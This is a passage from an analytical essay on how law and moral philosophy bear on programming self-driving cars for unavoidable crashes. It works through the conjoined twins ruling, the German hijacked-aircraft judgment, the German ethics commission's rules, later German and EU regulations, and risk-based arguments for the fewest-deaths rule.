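- Lord Justice Robert Walker held that the surgeons' purpose would be to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. He thought that separation was in the interests of both girls, since it would give each of them a whole body of her own.

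Brooke doubted that English law draws a sharp line between justifications and excuses. *Necessity as a Justification in Re A (Children)* argues that his decision nevertheless makes sense only as a justification. That seems right, because surgeons who had asked a court for permission weeks in advance could not plausibly claim that they acted in panic. The case therefore shows that an English court can accept justification as a defence to a planned killing, and a programmer would need that kind of defence.

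Ward carefully limited the ruling to cases where nobody can save X without causing Y's death, Y's continued existence will inevitably kill X within a short time, and X could live independently but Y never could. Ana meets none of the conditions that concern Y, because she would live if the car went straight and she is no danger to the five.

### People who are already doomed

Brooke compared Mary's position with an incident in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. Dozens of people in the water could reach safety only by a rope ladder, and a young man, petrified by cold or fear, blocked it for at least ten minutes. An army corporal told others to push him off, which they did, and nobody saw him again. The legal scholar John Smith thought a judge could easily distinguish this from the cabin boy's case. Nobody had to choose a victim, because the man was the only person on the ladder, and he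 was keeping the others from safety.

Brooke added the example of a pilotless aircraft that is running out of fuel and heading for a town. The people on board will die anyway, so bringing the plane down on waste ground would save the town without selecting anyone for death. (German law gives more protection to people who are about to die in any case.)

These examples do not help with Ana, who is neither doomed nor in anyone's way. But Brooke also quoted a case much closer to hers, from the legal scholar Glanville Williams. In it, a pilot's engine fails over a city. Williams thought it praiseworthy to come down in a street, killing or injuring a few pedestrians, instead of in a crowded sports stadium. Like Foot's tram driver, the pilot will kill people either way and can only reduce the number, so the case supports the fewest-deaths rule. Stephen had raised a similar case, in which a ship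 can avoid hitting another ship only by running down a small boat, though he would have left such cases to a jury.

But Williams and Stephen were writing as scholars, and none of the three cases involved a vehicle that would kill somebody whichever way it went. The rulings therefore leave the Ana case open. A lawyer could use Williams's pilot to argue that the left turn is lawful, or Ward's conditions to argue that it is not.

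### What the judges decided about lives

The courts in the three cases said less about the value of lives than Coleridge's question suggests. Ward made the clearest statement, that the twins' lives were equal in value. This is hard to reconcile with person-weighted rules, but it doesn't settle whether five equal lives count for more than one.

Ward did set Jodie's prospect of a normal lifespan against the few months that Mary would lose, and he found the balance "heavily in Jodie's favour". He insisted that he was weighing the benefits of the treatment and not the worth of the girls. That distinction is fair. But English law is less strict on this point than the critics who might cite it, because anyone who believes that no loss to one person can be balanced against a gain to another would have to reject Ward's reasoning.

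Bertha Wilson of the Supreme Court of Canada came closer than any other judge to rejecting the fewest-deaths rule. She wrote in 1984 that a court could not justify an act by "a mere utilitarian calculation" of lives saved, and that necessity could never justify taking a life. But she was writing only for herself, in a case about a ship carrying cannabis in which nobody had died. Ward quoted her but disagreed, because a court that protects both twins' right to life equally still has to decide what to do when it cannot protect both.

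Much of the judges' caution is about who should escape punishment. A royal commission warned in 1846 that people in danger tend to exaggerate it and to undervalue other people's lives. Stephen worried that such people would be too quick to claim any exception the law allowed. Coleridge feared that the defence would become a cloak for "unbridled passion and atrocious crime". These are good reasons to deny sailors a defence, even if some of the killings do save lives.

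Such reasons have less force against a program. A regulator can examine the code long before anyone is in danger, just as the judges examined the operation before the surgeons began. Brooke relied on that advance review when he dismissed Stephen's worry in the twins' case.

In another respect, a manufacturer is worse off than the sailors. According to LegalFly's *Case summary R v Dudley and Stephens 1884*, the authorities reduced Dudley and Stephens's death sentences to six months in prison, the same term that Holmes received. They could uphold a strict rule and still be merciful because the men had acted in terror and misery. A company that sells thousands of cars with the same program can't claim mercy on those grounds.

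### If Ana's friends try to stop the car

George Christie, who devised the example of the van Gogh and the family Bible, makes another argument against treating such killings as justified. When an act is justified, other people may help carry it out, and nobody may lawfully use force to prevent it. So if a bystander is justified in turning a runaway trolley towards one person, that person's family may not use force to stop the bystander. If they try, the bystander or anyone else may use force against them.

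Suppose Ana's brother could prevent the left turn by remotely disabling the car's steering. If the turn is justified, he has no right to do this, and a stranger may hold him down while the car runs over his sister. Most people would find that hard to accept. Christie concludes that an innocent bystander's right not to be killed is stronger than other people's claim to be rescued.

Yet courts sometimes accept this consequence. When Mary's parents tried to prevent the operation that would kill her, the judges overruled them. The argument also assumes that the five are only asking for rescue. If the program is like Foot's tram driver, the five also have a right not to be killed. Anyone who thinks going straight is justified must then allow a stranger to hold down the brothers of the five. Christie's argument favours Ana only if the program is like the bystander at the switch.

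### Santoni de Sio's rules for programmers

From these cases and others, Santoni de Sio drew tentative conclusions about how to program cars. The main ones about harm to people are these:

- There may in principle be circumstances in which a manufacturer may program a car to kill, as the case of the twins suggests.
- A program that systematically hits people who would not be involved in the accident but for the car's decision seems unacceptable.
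- A program may deliberately hit another self-driving car only in very specific circumstances, which are unlikely to occur soon.
- A car may not hit a pedestrian or cyclist if it could hit another vehicle instead, even if the pedestrian or cyclist was careless.
- A car may not choose which vehicle to hit according to how well each protects its occupants.
- A public authority, preferably an elected one, should make these decisions.

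To show how narrow the first conclusion is, Santoni de Sio describes six vehicles that are about to fall from a high bridge. One of them, a self-driving car, can hit another so that only the vehicle it hits goes over. That vehicle is out of control and will otherwise push all the others off, and its only occupant is a toddler. The child will die in any case and is unintentionally causing the others' deaths, as Mary was, so hitting the vehicle might be lawful, though no car can yet sense and calculate all this.

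The second conclusion matters most for the fewest-deaths rule. It protects the non-involved person, someone who was in no danger until the vehicle turned towards them. Ana seems to be such a person, so the car would have to go straight and kill the five. Santoni de Sio bases this conclusion partly on the cabin boy's case and partly on Christie's view of the right to life. He also appeals to the conceptual and epistemic versions of the incommensurability objection, which support it much less.

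### Keeling's restricted Pareto principle

Keeling replied to Santoni de Sio in 2018 that if we consult the law to get around moral disagreement, the answer cannot depend on premises that one side rejects. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, do not believe that lives are incommensurable or that a right to life can forbid saving the greater number, so they have no reason to accept Santoni de Sio's conclusions. Santoni de Sio could say that the law is a practical compromise, but utilitarians can answer that a moral problem needs a moral solution.

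Keeling looked for a rule that both sides could accept, and found one in the difference between the twins' case and the cabin boy's. It uses the idea of a Pareto efficient outcome, one to which no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. His restricted Pareto principle applies when three conditions hold:

1. Harm to at least one person is unavoidable.
2. The car has to choose how to distribute harm among different people.
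3. Exactly one of the possible distributions is Pareto efficient.

Other things being equal, programming the car to bring about that distribution is then justified. The principle doesn't imply that any other choice is unjustified when the conditions aren't met.

The outcomes for the twins are as follows, with 1 for survival and 0 for death, ignoring the small risk that Jodie would die in surgery.

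| | Jodie | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 1 | 0 |
| Do not operate | 0 | 0 |

Operating is better for Jodie and no worse for Mary, so it leads to the only efficient outcome. In the cabin boy's case, killing any one of the four would have saved the other three. Each of those outcomes is efficient, since sparing one victim would have meant killing another, and the principle does not single out any of them.

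In Keeling's car example, a self-driving car with one passenger comes round a blind bend on a narrow country road and meets a human-driven car travelling fast towards it. If the self-driving car brakes, its passenger and the other driver will probably both die. If it swerves off the road, the passenger will probably die but the driver will live. If we write the passenger's outcome first, braking gives $(0,0)$ and swerving gives $(0,1)$. Swerving is better for the driver and no worse for the passenger, so the principle justifies it.

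This reasoning compares the passenger's fate if the car brakes with the passenger's fate if it swerves, and then does the same for the driver. It never compares the passenger with the driver, so the result would be the same if one were a child and the other ninety years old. A critic who thinks that lives have no common measure can therefore accept it.

Keeling argues that adherents of three rival theories can accept it too. Utilitarians can, because an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one always contains more well-being. So can followers of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which asks whether any single person could reasonably reject a principle, without adding people's claims together. The passenger would do no better under any other option and so has little to complain about. People who think that killing is worse than letting die can also accept it. Keeling points out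 that, on Kamm's account, killing someone means taking away life they would otherwise have had, and the passenger would have died anyway.

The last argument is the least convincing. Ward held that severing the twins' shared artery would count in law as killing Mary, even though she was dying, just as a lethal injection kills a terminally ill patient. The Archbishop of Westminster told the court that such an operation would be a grave injustice. Anyone who agrees with him will reject Keeling's principle, so the principle has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it.

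The table also simplifies the case that inspired it. Without the operation, Mary would have lived for some months, perhaps longer. If those months count, operating is worse for her, so both outcomes are efficient and the principle no longer applies. The table fits the view of Robert Walker, who thought more time alive would bring Mary no benefit, but not the views of Ward and Brooke, who accepted that the operation was against her interests. The simplification matters less in a car crash, where the passenger who dies either way may lose only a second or two.

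Where each person either lives or dies, the principle never conflicts with the fewest-deaths rule. If an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody compared with each alternative, it must also involve the fewest deaths. So when the principle applies, someone who objects to comparing lives has no reason to reject the fewest-deaths rule.

The rules give different results in the original Ana case. If Ana's outcome is listed first, going straight gives $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$ and going left gives $(0,1,1,1,1,1)$. Going straight is better for Ana but worse for each of the five, so both outcomes are Pareto efficient. Keeling's principle therefore does not select between them, and the same would be true if there were five hundred people ahead.

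## Human dignity and the laws written for driverless cars

When Keeling's principle gives no answer, as in the Ana case, many German lawyers would say that no other principle may decide the case by counting lives. On their view, nobody may offset one person's life against other people's, no matter how many others there are or how precisely someone could measure each life's worth. This is the normative reading of the objection about incommensurable lives, and it influenced the first comprehensive national law on driverless cars.

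### Price and dignity

The view owes much to Immanuel Kant, who distinguishes things that have a price from things that have dignity in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it. If a crash wrecks a taxi and the insurer supplies an identical one, the owner has lost only time. A thing has dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant thinks that human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality, and that one may therefore never treat a person merely as a means to an end.

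Dignity goes beyond the claim that lives have no common measure, because it also limits what one may do to people. The family Bible in Christie's example has no equivalent either, at least for its owners, but few people would think it wrong to burn it to keep a child from freezing. Someone who says that the survival of the five makes up for Ana's death treats her as replaceable, which Kant forbids.

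It is less clear that the car treats Ana this way by turning left. Its programmer may believe that nothing could make up for her death, and that going straight would cause five such losses. The car also does not use her as a means, because the turn would save the five just as well if nobody were standing on the left. In another well-known case, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley. He is used as a means, because the plan fails without him.

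Dignity makes more sense as a limit on how to treat people than as an enormous value attached to each life. If each life had infinite value, five deaths would be no worse than one, but the deaths of Ben and Carl together would also be no worse than Ben's alone, since twice infinity is still infinity. Yet even Taurek would save both if he could. It is hard to say where the limit lies, and in 2006 a German court had to do so.

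### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he got a telephone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. The man turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after he got the call. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the law.

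The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void for two reasons. First, the constitution does not let the federal government use military weapons against accidents and disasters at home. Second, killing the innocent people on board would violate their human dignity. The judges held that every human life is equally valuable, and that parliament may limit the right to life by statute but may never disregard human dignity. Hijackers have already taken away the passengers' control over what happens to them. If the state then kills the passengers to save others, it too treats them as "mere objects".

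The judges also rejected five arguments in favour of the law:

- People who board an aircraft consent to the risk that the state will shoot it down. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers will die anyway. The judges replied that the constitution protects a life however little of it is left, and that nobody on the ground can usually be sure that the passengers are beyond rescue.
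- The passengers have become part of the weapon. The judges thought that this treats people as things.
- Citizens must give up their lives if the community's survival depends on it. The judges left open whether there is such a duty, because the law was not about attacks meant to destroy the state.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The judges agreed, but held that it may use only constitutional means, and that the passengers have a right to its protection too.

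They did not think dignity protects attackers who are alone on board. Attackers can turn back at any time, and making them bear the consequences of their own plan treats them as responsible people. So the state may sometimes kill to save lives, but it may not kill people who did nothing to cause the danger, and this includes everyone in the Ana case.

Ana's position is better than the passengers' in one way, because they would probably have died within minutes anyway and she would go on living. Unlike Lord Justice Brooke in the example of the pilotless aircraft, the German judges did not think the passengers' imminent deaths made killing them any easier to justify, so they would presumably give Ana at least as much protection.

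But the ruling fits her case badly in another way. If the air force holds its fire, hijackers kill the people on the ground, and the state has only failed to stop them. The car has no hijacker, and if it goes straight on, it runs over five people who are as innocent as Ana. By ordering every car to keep straight, the state would decide their fate as one-sidedly as it decided the passengers' in the Aviation Security Act. Anyone who relies on the ruling to protect Ana has to show that going straight merely lets the five die rather than killing them.

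A pilots' association had also told the court that interceptor crews can learn very little about what is happening on board, so an order to fire would rest largely on guesswork. The judges thought this made the law even harder to defend. A crash program also acts on uncertain information, but counting people in the road is much easier than guessing what a hijacker intends.

The judges decided only what the state may authorise. They left open whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime. A carmaker is not the state, but a law requiring carmakers to install the fewest-deaths rule would be an act of the state. According to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives.

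### The railway official

German criminal lawyers were discussing similar crashes long before this ruling. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a car that can no longer stop, with people ahead and on both sides. He asked whether courts should punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not".

Hans Welzel's 1951 version is closer to the Ana case. A freight wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a passenger train standing in a station. At the last moment a railway official switches the wagon on to a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knew it would.

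Under the German criminal code, necessity justifies an act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. The prevailing view is that many lives do not outweigh a few, so the official has acted unlawfully. He may still escape punishment. The code excuses people who kill to save themselves or someone close to them, and many scholars would extend an unwritten excuse to the official, who saves strangers. Welzel thought the official was not to blame and was even ethically bound to switch the points.

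So German lawyers can call an act unlawful and still think it was the right thing to do. Like any excuse, this helps a person who had seconds to decide, but not a carmaker. Kirchmair similarly argues that the verdicts of Kohler and Welzel cannot simply become rules for programmers. The two were asking afterwards whether one person deserved punishment, while a legislature has to decide beforehand what all cars should do.

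German law is also strict for a historical reason. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf traces its strictness to the Nazi murder of mentally ill patients. After the war, doctors who had handed patients over to the killing centres claimed they had sacrificed a few to save the rest, and courts found many of these claims untrue. That history is a good reason to distrust officials who say they had to choose victims. It counts most heavily against weighting people by health or usefulness, which the fewest-deaths rule does not do.

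### Rule 9 and its exceptions

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and a former judge of the constitutional court, Udo Di Fabio, chaired them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) agreed on 20 rules, four of which bear on unavoidable collisions:

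- Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals before all other considerations of usefulness. It allows the licensing of automated cars only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers.
- Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame, and a program cannot copy a judgement that courts reach only afterwards, in the light of special circumstances.
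- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. But it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that those who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice non-involved people.

Even Rule 7 needed a compromise, because damage to property can also hurt people. Hitting a road tanker instead of a person may cause an oil spill, and damage to a power line may black out a city. The commission chose the simple rule anyway, because a car can follow it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases. Someone could defend the fewest-deaths rule in the same way, as a workable rule that is sometimes wrong, but the commission thought this was not good enough for choices between lives.

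Rule 9 supports both sides in the Ana case. If the car turns left because five is more than one, it offsets Ana against the five, which the rule forbids. But the car turns left because its makers programmed it to reduce the number of victims, which may be justifiable under the same rule.

The commission's explanation does not remove the conflict. The commission accepts the ruling on hijacked aircraft but distinguishes crash programs from it because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. It compares such programs to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified in advance but lowers everybody's risk. A commission member drew the same contrast in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. The commission still refuses to conclude that one person may be sacrificed for several. It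 calls any killing by an automated vehicle "wrong without exception" and the individual "sacrosanct".

The commission then allowed that things might be different when several people are already in imminent danger, and that it would seem reasonable in that case to take the course that kills the fewest. It admitted that its members had not agreed on this and recommended further study.

How much this exception allows depends on who is already in danger. Suppose the car is heading for Ben, Carl and a third man, Dan, and can swerve so that it hits only Dan. Swerving is better for Ben and Carl and no worse for Dan, so Keeling's principle is enough to justify it. If the car must hit either Dan alone or both Ben and Carl, all three may be in danger from the start, but sparing the pair requires counting lives. Kirchmair connects the exception with Kohler's driver, who will kill somebody whichever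 way he steers. On that broad reading, Ana is in as much danger as the five from the moment the brakes fail, and the exception covers her case too.

The commission was more definite about liability. It compared a crash program to an airbag that inflates wrongly and kills someone. The death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to make the system safe. A carmaker could therefore avoid liability for Ana's death even if the law did not treat the death as justified.

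The commission also discussed people inside the car. Suppose a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A driver might choose to die for the children, but if the car is programmed to go over the cliff, someone else has decided that the driver will die. The commission concluded that nobody may impose such a sacrifice on a car's user. This conflicts with the fewest-deaths rule, which would send the car over the cliff. The argument from the driver's freedom is weaker for a driverless taxi, though, because a passenger without a steering wheel can't make that decision however the car is programmed.

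### Who counts as non-involved

Rule 9's ban on sacrificing non-involved people would give Ana the protection that the rest of the rule leaves in doubt, but only if she counts as non-involved. The commission did not define the term.

Santoni de Sio concludes that people who were in no danger until the vehicle turned towards them should be protected. Foot's distinction between the duty not to harm and the weaker duty to help supports this if the program is like the bystander at the switch, because the five people already in danger are then owed only help.

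A different definition is based on people's relation to traffic. Someone sitting in a café may expect to be safe there and has not accepted the dangers of the road.

Thomson defended a similar idea in 1976. In her example, a runaway trolley is heading for five railway workers who know the danger and are paid extra for it. On the other track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there, promising that it was safe. Thomson thinks that if the mayor has to choose, the picnicker has the stronger claim on him and the trolley should continue towards the five.

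The table applies both definitions to the Ana case, on the assumption that the car must spare non-involved people if it can and otherwise minimise deaths. The case does not specify whether anyone is on the pavement.

| Where people are standing | Non-involved means "in no danger until the car turns" | Non-involved means "outside traffic" |
|---|---|---|
| All six in the road | straight on, killing the five | left, killing Ana |
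| Ana on the pavement, the five in the road | straight on, killing the five | straight on, killing the five |
| Ana in the road, the five on the pavement | straight on, killing the five | left, killing Ana |

The last row is a problem for the first definition. The five are waiting on the pavement and have as much reason to feel safe as anyone, but they lose their protection because the car happens to be pointing at them. The definition also assumes that there is a course the car would follow if nobody intervened. On a bend, "straight on" could mean following the lane or leaving the road in the direction the car is already moving. If the programmer has to choose between these, that choice also determines who is non-involved.

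The second definition avoids both problems, and a regulator can easily test whether a car ever drives on to an occupied pavement. It is less convincing about people in the road, because Thomson's workers took a dangerous job for extra pay, while a pedestrian on a crossing may only want to reach a shop. And if the protection is absolute, the car must run into a whole school class on the crossing to spare one person on the pavement.

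The commission's wording suggests another definition, because it contrasts non-involved people with those who help to create the risks of traffic. Passengers help to create those risks, but pedestrians hardly do, even when they are in the road. Under this definition, all six people in the Ana case would be non-involved, and the rule would forbid both manoeuvres.

Of these definitions, protecting people outside traffic is the easiest to defend, and it only amends the fewest-deaths rule. The program would first rule out any manoeuvre that would hit people on pavements or in buildings, unless no other was available, and then choose whichever remaining manoeuvre would kill the fewest people. This would protect Ana on the pavement but not in the road.

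### What became law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021. Section 1e(2) requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid harming one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

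The third condition rules out weights for age, sex or health, including Evans and colleagues' sample ranking. But parliament left out the rest of Rule 9. As Kirchmair points out, the Act neither forbids offsetting victims nor requires a car to protect as many people as possible. A carmaker could argue that reducing harm means killing one person instead of five. A lawyer for Ana's family could answer that courts must interpret the Act in line with the constitution, and so with the ruling on hijacked aircraft.

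A year later, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr issued a decree on the approval and operation of such cars, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament most recently amended in May 2026. As issued, it contained what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. Under this rule, if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not treat protecting those other people as less important.

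This rules out a program that always favours passengers, but it too is unclear about numbers. In Nyholm's example of the five passengers and the pedestrian on the pavement, the fewest-deaths rule sacrifices the pedestrian because they are one person against five, not because they are outside the car. One could argue that this treats everybody equally, or that it puts the passengers' protection above the pedestrian's, which the decree forbids.

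The European Union adopted similar rules in August 2022. Annex II of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, bans weighting people's lives by personal characteristics and forbids cars to put the lives of people inside above those of people outside. It also requires emergency manoeuvres that "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users". Kirchmair notes that this requirement might or might not include steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one.

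The same annex adds that a car's strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is easy to reconcile with the ban on using personal characteristics if vulnerability means that a cyclist has less protection than someone in a car. It is harder if vulnerability also means that an old person is more likely to die from the same impact, because frailty is a personal characteristic.

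Taken at their word, the German and EU rules of 2021 and 2022 leave a manufacturer several options.

| Program | What it does in the Ana case | Do the rules expressly forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | kills Ana | no |
| Always keep straight | kills the five | no, but it is hard to describe as reducing harm |
| Random draw | kills either Ana or the five | no |
| Weights for age | depends on their ages | yes |
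| Passengers always first | gives no answer, because the car is empty | yes |

Rules elsewhere settle even less. An expert group appointed by the European Commission declined in 2020 to prescribe solutions to dilemmas and wanted the public to help find them. When Kirchmair surveyed American law in 2023, no federal or state rule covered such choices. In Arizona, for example, a driverless car whose system fails must achieve a "minimal risk condition", which usually means getting safely out of the way. At the United Nations, a 2022 amendment to Regulation No. 157 allowed automated cars to change lanes and drive at up to 130 kilometres per hour on motorways in countries that apply it, but it did not cover whom the cars should spare.

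Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard by crashing very rarely, whichever way it turned in the Ana case.

### A duty to protect the larger group

Kirchmair thinks that legislators should not leave the choice to manufacturers, and that European human rights law may favour saving the larger group. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. It limits when the state may kill, but also obliges it to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable deaths, for instance by setting an alcohol limit for drivers. Kirchmair argues that if self-driving cars make the roads much safer, this duty requires the state to allow them and also applies to how they crash.

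On his account, every policy affects someone's right to life. A state that prescribes the fewest-deaths rule shares responsibility for Ana's death, while one that forbids it lets five people die who could have been saved. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths over many crashes, and if the state sets no rule, companies decide. Every policy therefore needs a justification, including keeping straight.

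The constitutional court had rejected a similar argument about people on the ground, because the duty to protect life does not permit unconstitutional means. Kirchmair replies that the Convention does not explicitly guarantee dignity as the German constitution does. He also argues that hijackings are a poor guide to road traffic, because they involve deliberate killing and the near-certain death of innocent passengers, while a car usually has to compare the chances of different injuries.

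Kirchmair also cites the European Court of Human Rights on the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used gas against terrorists who were holding hostages. The court held that using the gas did not violate the right to life because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. But the gas was also meant to save the hostages, as Kirchmair concedes, while the left turn would not help Ana. Nor does her case fit any of the exceptions listed in Article 2, such as defending someone against unlawful violence. Kirchmair therefore concludes only that the Convention arguably neither forbids nor requires the fewest-deaths rule, though the duty to protect might favour the larger group even when the smaller one is almost certain to die.

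His argument shows that keeping straight needs a defence, but not that five people have a stronger claim to protection than one. The state owes Ana protection too. Its duty towards each person supports a preference for the larger group only if people's claims can be added together, which numbers sceptics deny.

Kirchmair offers further reasons to count lives, of uneven quality. He argues that valuing one life as much as several would, in the extreme, lead to human extinction, because one person cannot reproduce alone. That shows at most that the survival of the species matters, and no car crash threatens it. He also notes that the law punishes genocide differently from murder, but genocide is a separate crime because of the intent to destroy a group, not because of the number of dead. The law of war is a better example. It can permit an attack that will kill civilians if their number is proportionate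 to the military advantage, so lawyers do sometimes count lives.

Hilgendorf, who led the ethics commission's working group on unavoidable harm, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that saving many people cannot justify killing one. But he thinks the view that one life weighs as much as any number of others "may only be sustained if such decisions remain textbook fictions". He therefore distinguishes degrees of wrong. He holds that killing Ana would be unlawful, that killing the five would be worse, and that there is a moral and legal duty "to keep the number of fatalities as low as possible".

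This explains how Welzel's official could act unlawfully and still do what he should. It is also close to Foot's advice that the tram driver should do the least injury he can. One drawback is that a manufacturer would have a legal duty to install a program that sometimes does something unlawful. The commission's comparison with airbags might protect the manufacturer from liability, but it would not make Hilgendorf's position acceptable to someone who thinks the state may never require a wrong.

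The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger had taken that stricter line in 2017, arguing that the right to life forbids anyone to give an algorithm the option of killing the fewest people, and that offsetting lives would violate human dignity under Austrian law as well. Other Austrian lawyers disagree, and Austria's constitution has no explicit general guarantee of dignity like Germany's. Her view also leaves programmers with a practical problem. If they may not make the car turn left on the ground that this would kill fewer people, they still need a reason to make it go straight and kill more.

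The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin accept that nobody may treat a person as a mere tool, but deny that a program that minimises deaths does so. They argue that the person the car hits is also one of the people the program was meant to protect. The passengers on the hijacked aircraft could not have said that about the order to shoot it down. Ana could say it only if the program's makers are entitled to count the protection it gave her before anyone knew where she would be standing.

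## Whether a rule chosen before the victims are known escapes the objection

The argument that Ana's earlier protection counts comes from a dispute about whether to allow self-driving cars at all. The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out in 2013 that if such cars halved American road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) take this worry seriously in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They think a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights for the benefit of others, however many, but they deny that allowing the cars would do this.

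Their reason is that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time, not on what happens later. Someone who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen sensibly, even if the plane crashes. Similarly, gluing a car's windscreen into its frame makes people safer overall, though it may occasionally delay a rescue briefly while someone bleeds to death. The glued windscreen was still in that person's interest. On this view, a safety measure sacrifices nobody as long as it doesn't raise the risks to any identifiable group.

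Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defended introducing self-driving cars, not the fewest-deaths rule. But if we extend their reasoning to crash programs, it seems to avoid comparing one person's life with another's.

### Each person's own risk

Suppose the six people in the Ana case know the brakes will fail but not where they will be standing, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six places. Each then has a 1/6 chance of standing alone on the left and a 5/6 chance of being among the five ahead.

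| Program | Chance of dying when alone | Chance of dying among the five | Each person's overall chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anyone who wants to live will prefer the program that turns left, because it gives them a lower chance of dying. Ana can work this out without knowing what her life is worth or whether it has any common measure with Ben's. The other five reason in the same way. Since all six prefer left, nobody has to add up their claims, and left would win even under the unanimity rule that resembles Taurek's view.

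In one of Taurek's examples, a coastguard captain can evacuate only one end of an island before a volcano erupts. Taurek allowed that the captain may have a duty to go to the larger group if everyone with an equal claim on the boat had reason to accept that policy in advance.

In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare defends a general version of the argument. Some moral theories, including some that forbid certain acts whatever their benefits, occasionally imply that people should not do what is "expectedly best for everybody", meaning best for each person given the probabilities. Hare thinks these theories are mistaken. It is fine to act in a person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and dealing with a group may consist of many such individual dealings. If Ana were the only person affected, nobody would object to a program that cut her risk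 from 5/6 to 1/6, and the programmer does this for her and for each of the others.

Hare's earlier book, *The Limits of Kindness*, also considers conflicts of interest. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it starts from the idea that a minimally decent person treats an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer it. That idea alone gives no guidance when helping one person means harming another. Not knowing who will stand where helps, because people's interests don't conflict until they take their places.

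A critic can still resist the step from individuals to the group. If each of the six faced a separate 1/6 risk, there would be about a 33% chance that nobody died. In the Ana case the risks are linked, so exactly one person is certain to die, and the program saves the others by steering towards that person. Each individual's risk is the same in both situations, so someone who accepts separate risks but not linked ones must object to how the death comes about. That position is coherent, and people who believe in a strict right not to be killed already hold it.

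### Someone who always rides alone

Real road users aren't equally likely to occupy every place. Suppose that Eva always cycles alone, while five colleagues always share a taxi. A self-driving car with failed brakes is equally likely to be heading for Eva or the taxi. It must hit one of them, and will kill everyone it hits. If the car always keeps straight or tosses a coin, each of the six people has a 1/2 chance of dying. Under the fewest-deaths rule, Eva is certain to die and the five are certain to live.

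The objection applies even if the programmer has never heard of Eva. Her risk rises from 1/2 to 1 so that five other people's risks fall from 1/2 to 0. To justify this to her, a defender of the rule must say that the five reductions together outweigh her increase. That requires aggregation, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

Most people are sometimes alone and sometimes in company. Let $p$ be the share of one-against-five collisions in which a particular person is the one. The fewest-deaths rule kills that person with probability $p$ and a coin kills them with probability 1/2, so the rule is better for them exactly when

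$$p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If everyone is involved in such collisions equally often, the average value of $p$ is 1/6, since one person in six is alone each time. Fewer than a third of people can then have a value above 1/2, so the rule is against the interests of at most a minority. In one-against-two collisions, however, the average is 1/3, and almost two-thirds of people could do better with a coin toss. The argument from self-interest is therefore weakest where the difference in numbers is small.

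Road-casualty figures show that danger is unequally distributed, but $p$ can't be calculated from them. The World Health Organization estimated that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, and that more than half of them were pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or others without a car to protect them. Nobody records how often these people would have been the smaller group in an unavoidable collision. Cyclists usually ride alone, but many commuters also drive alone, and pedestrians often cross the road in crowds. Bus passengers most clearly benefit from a fatality-minimising rule, because they are nearly always in the larger group.

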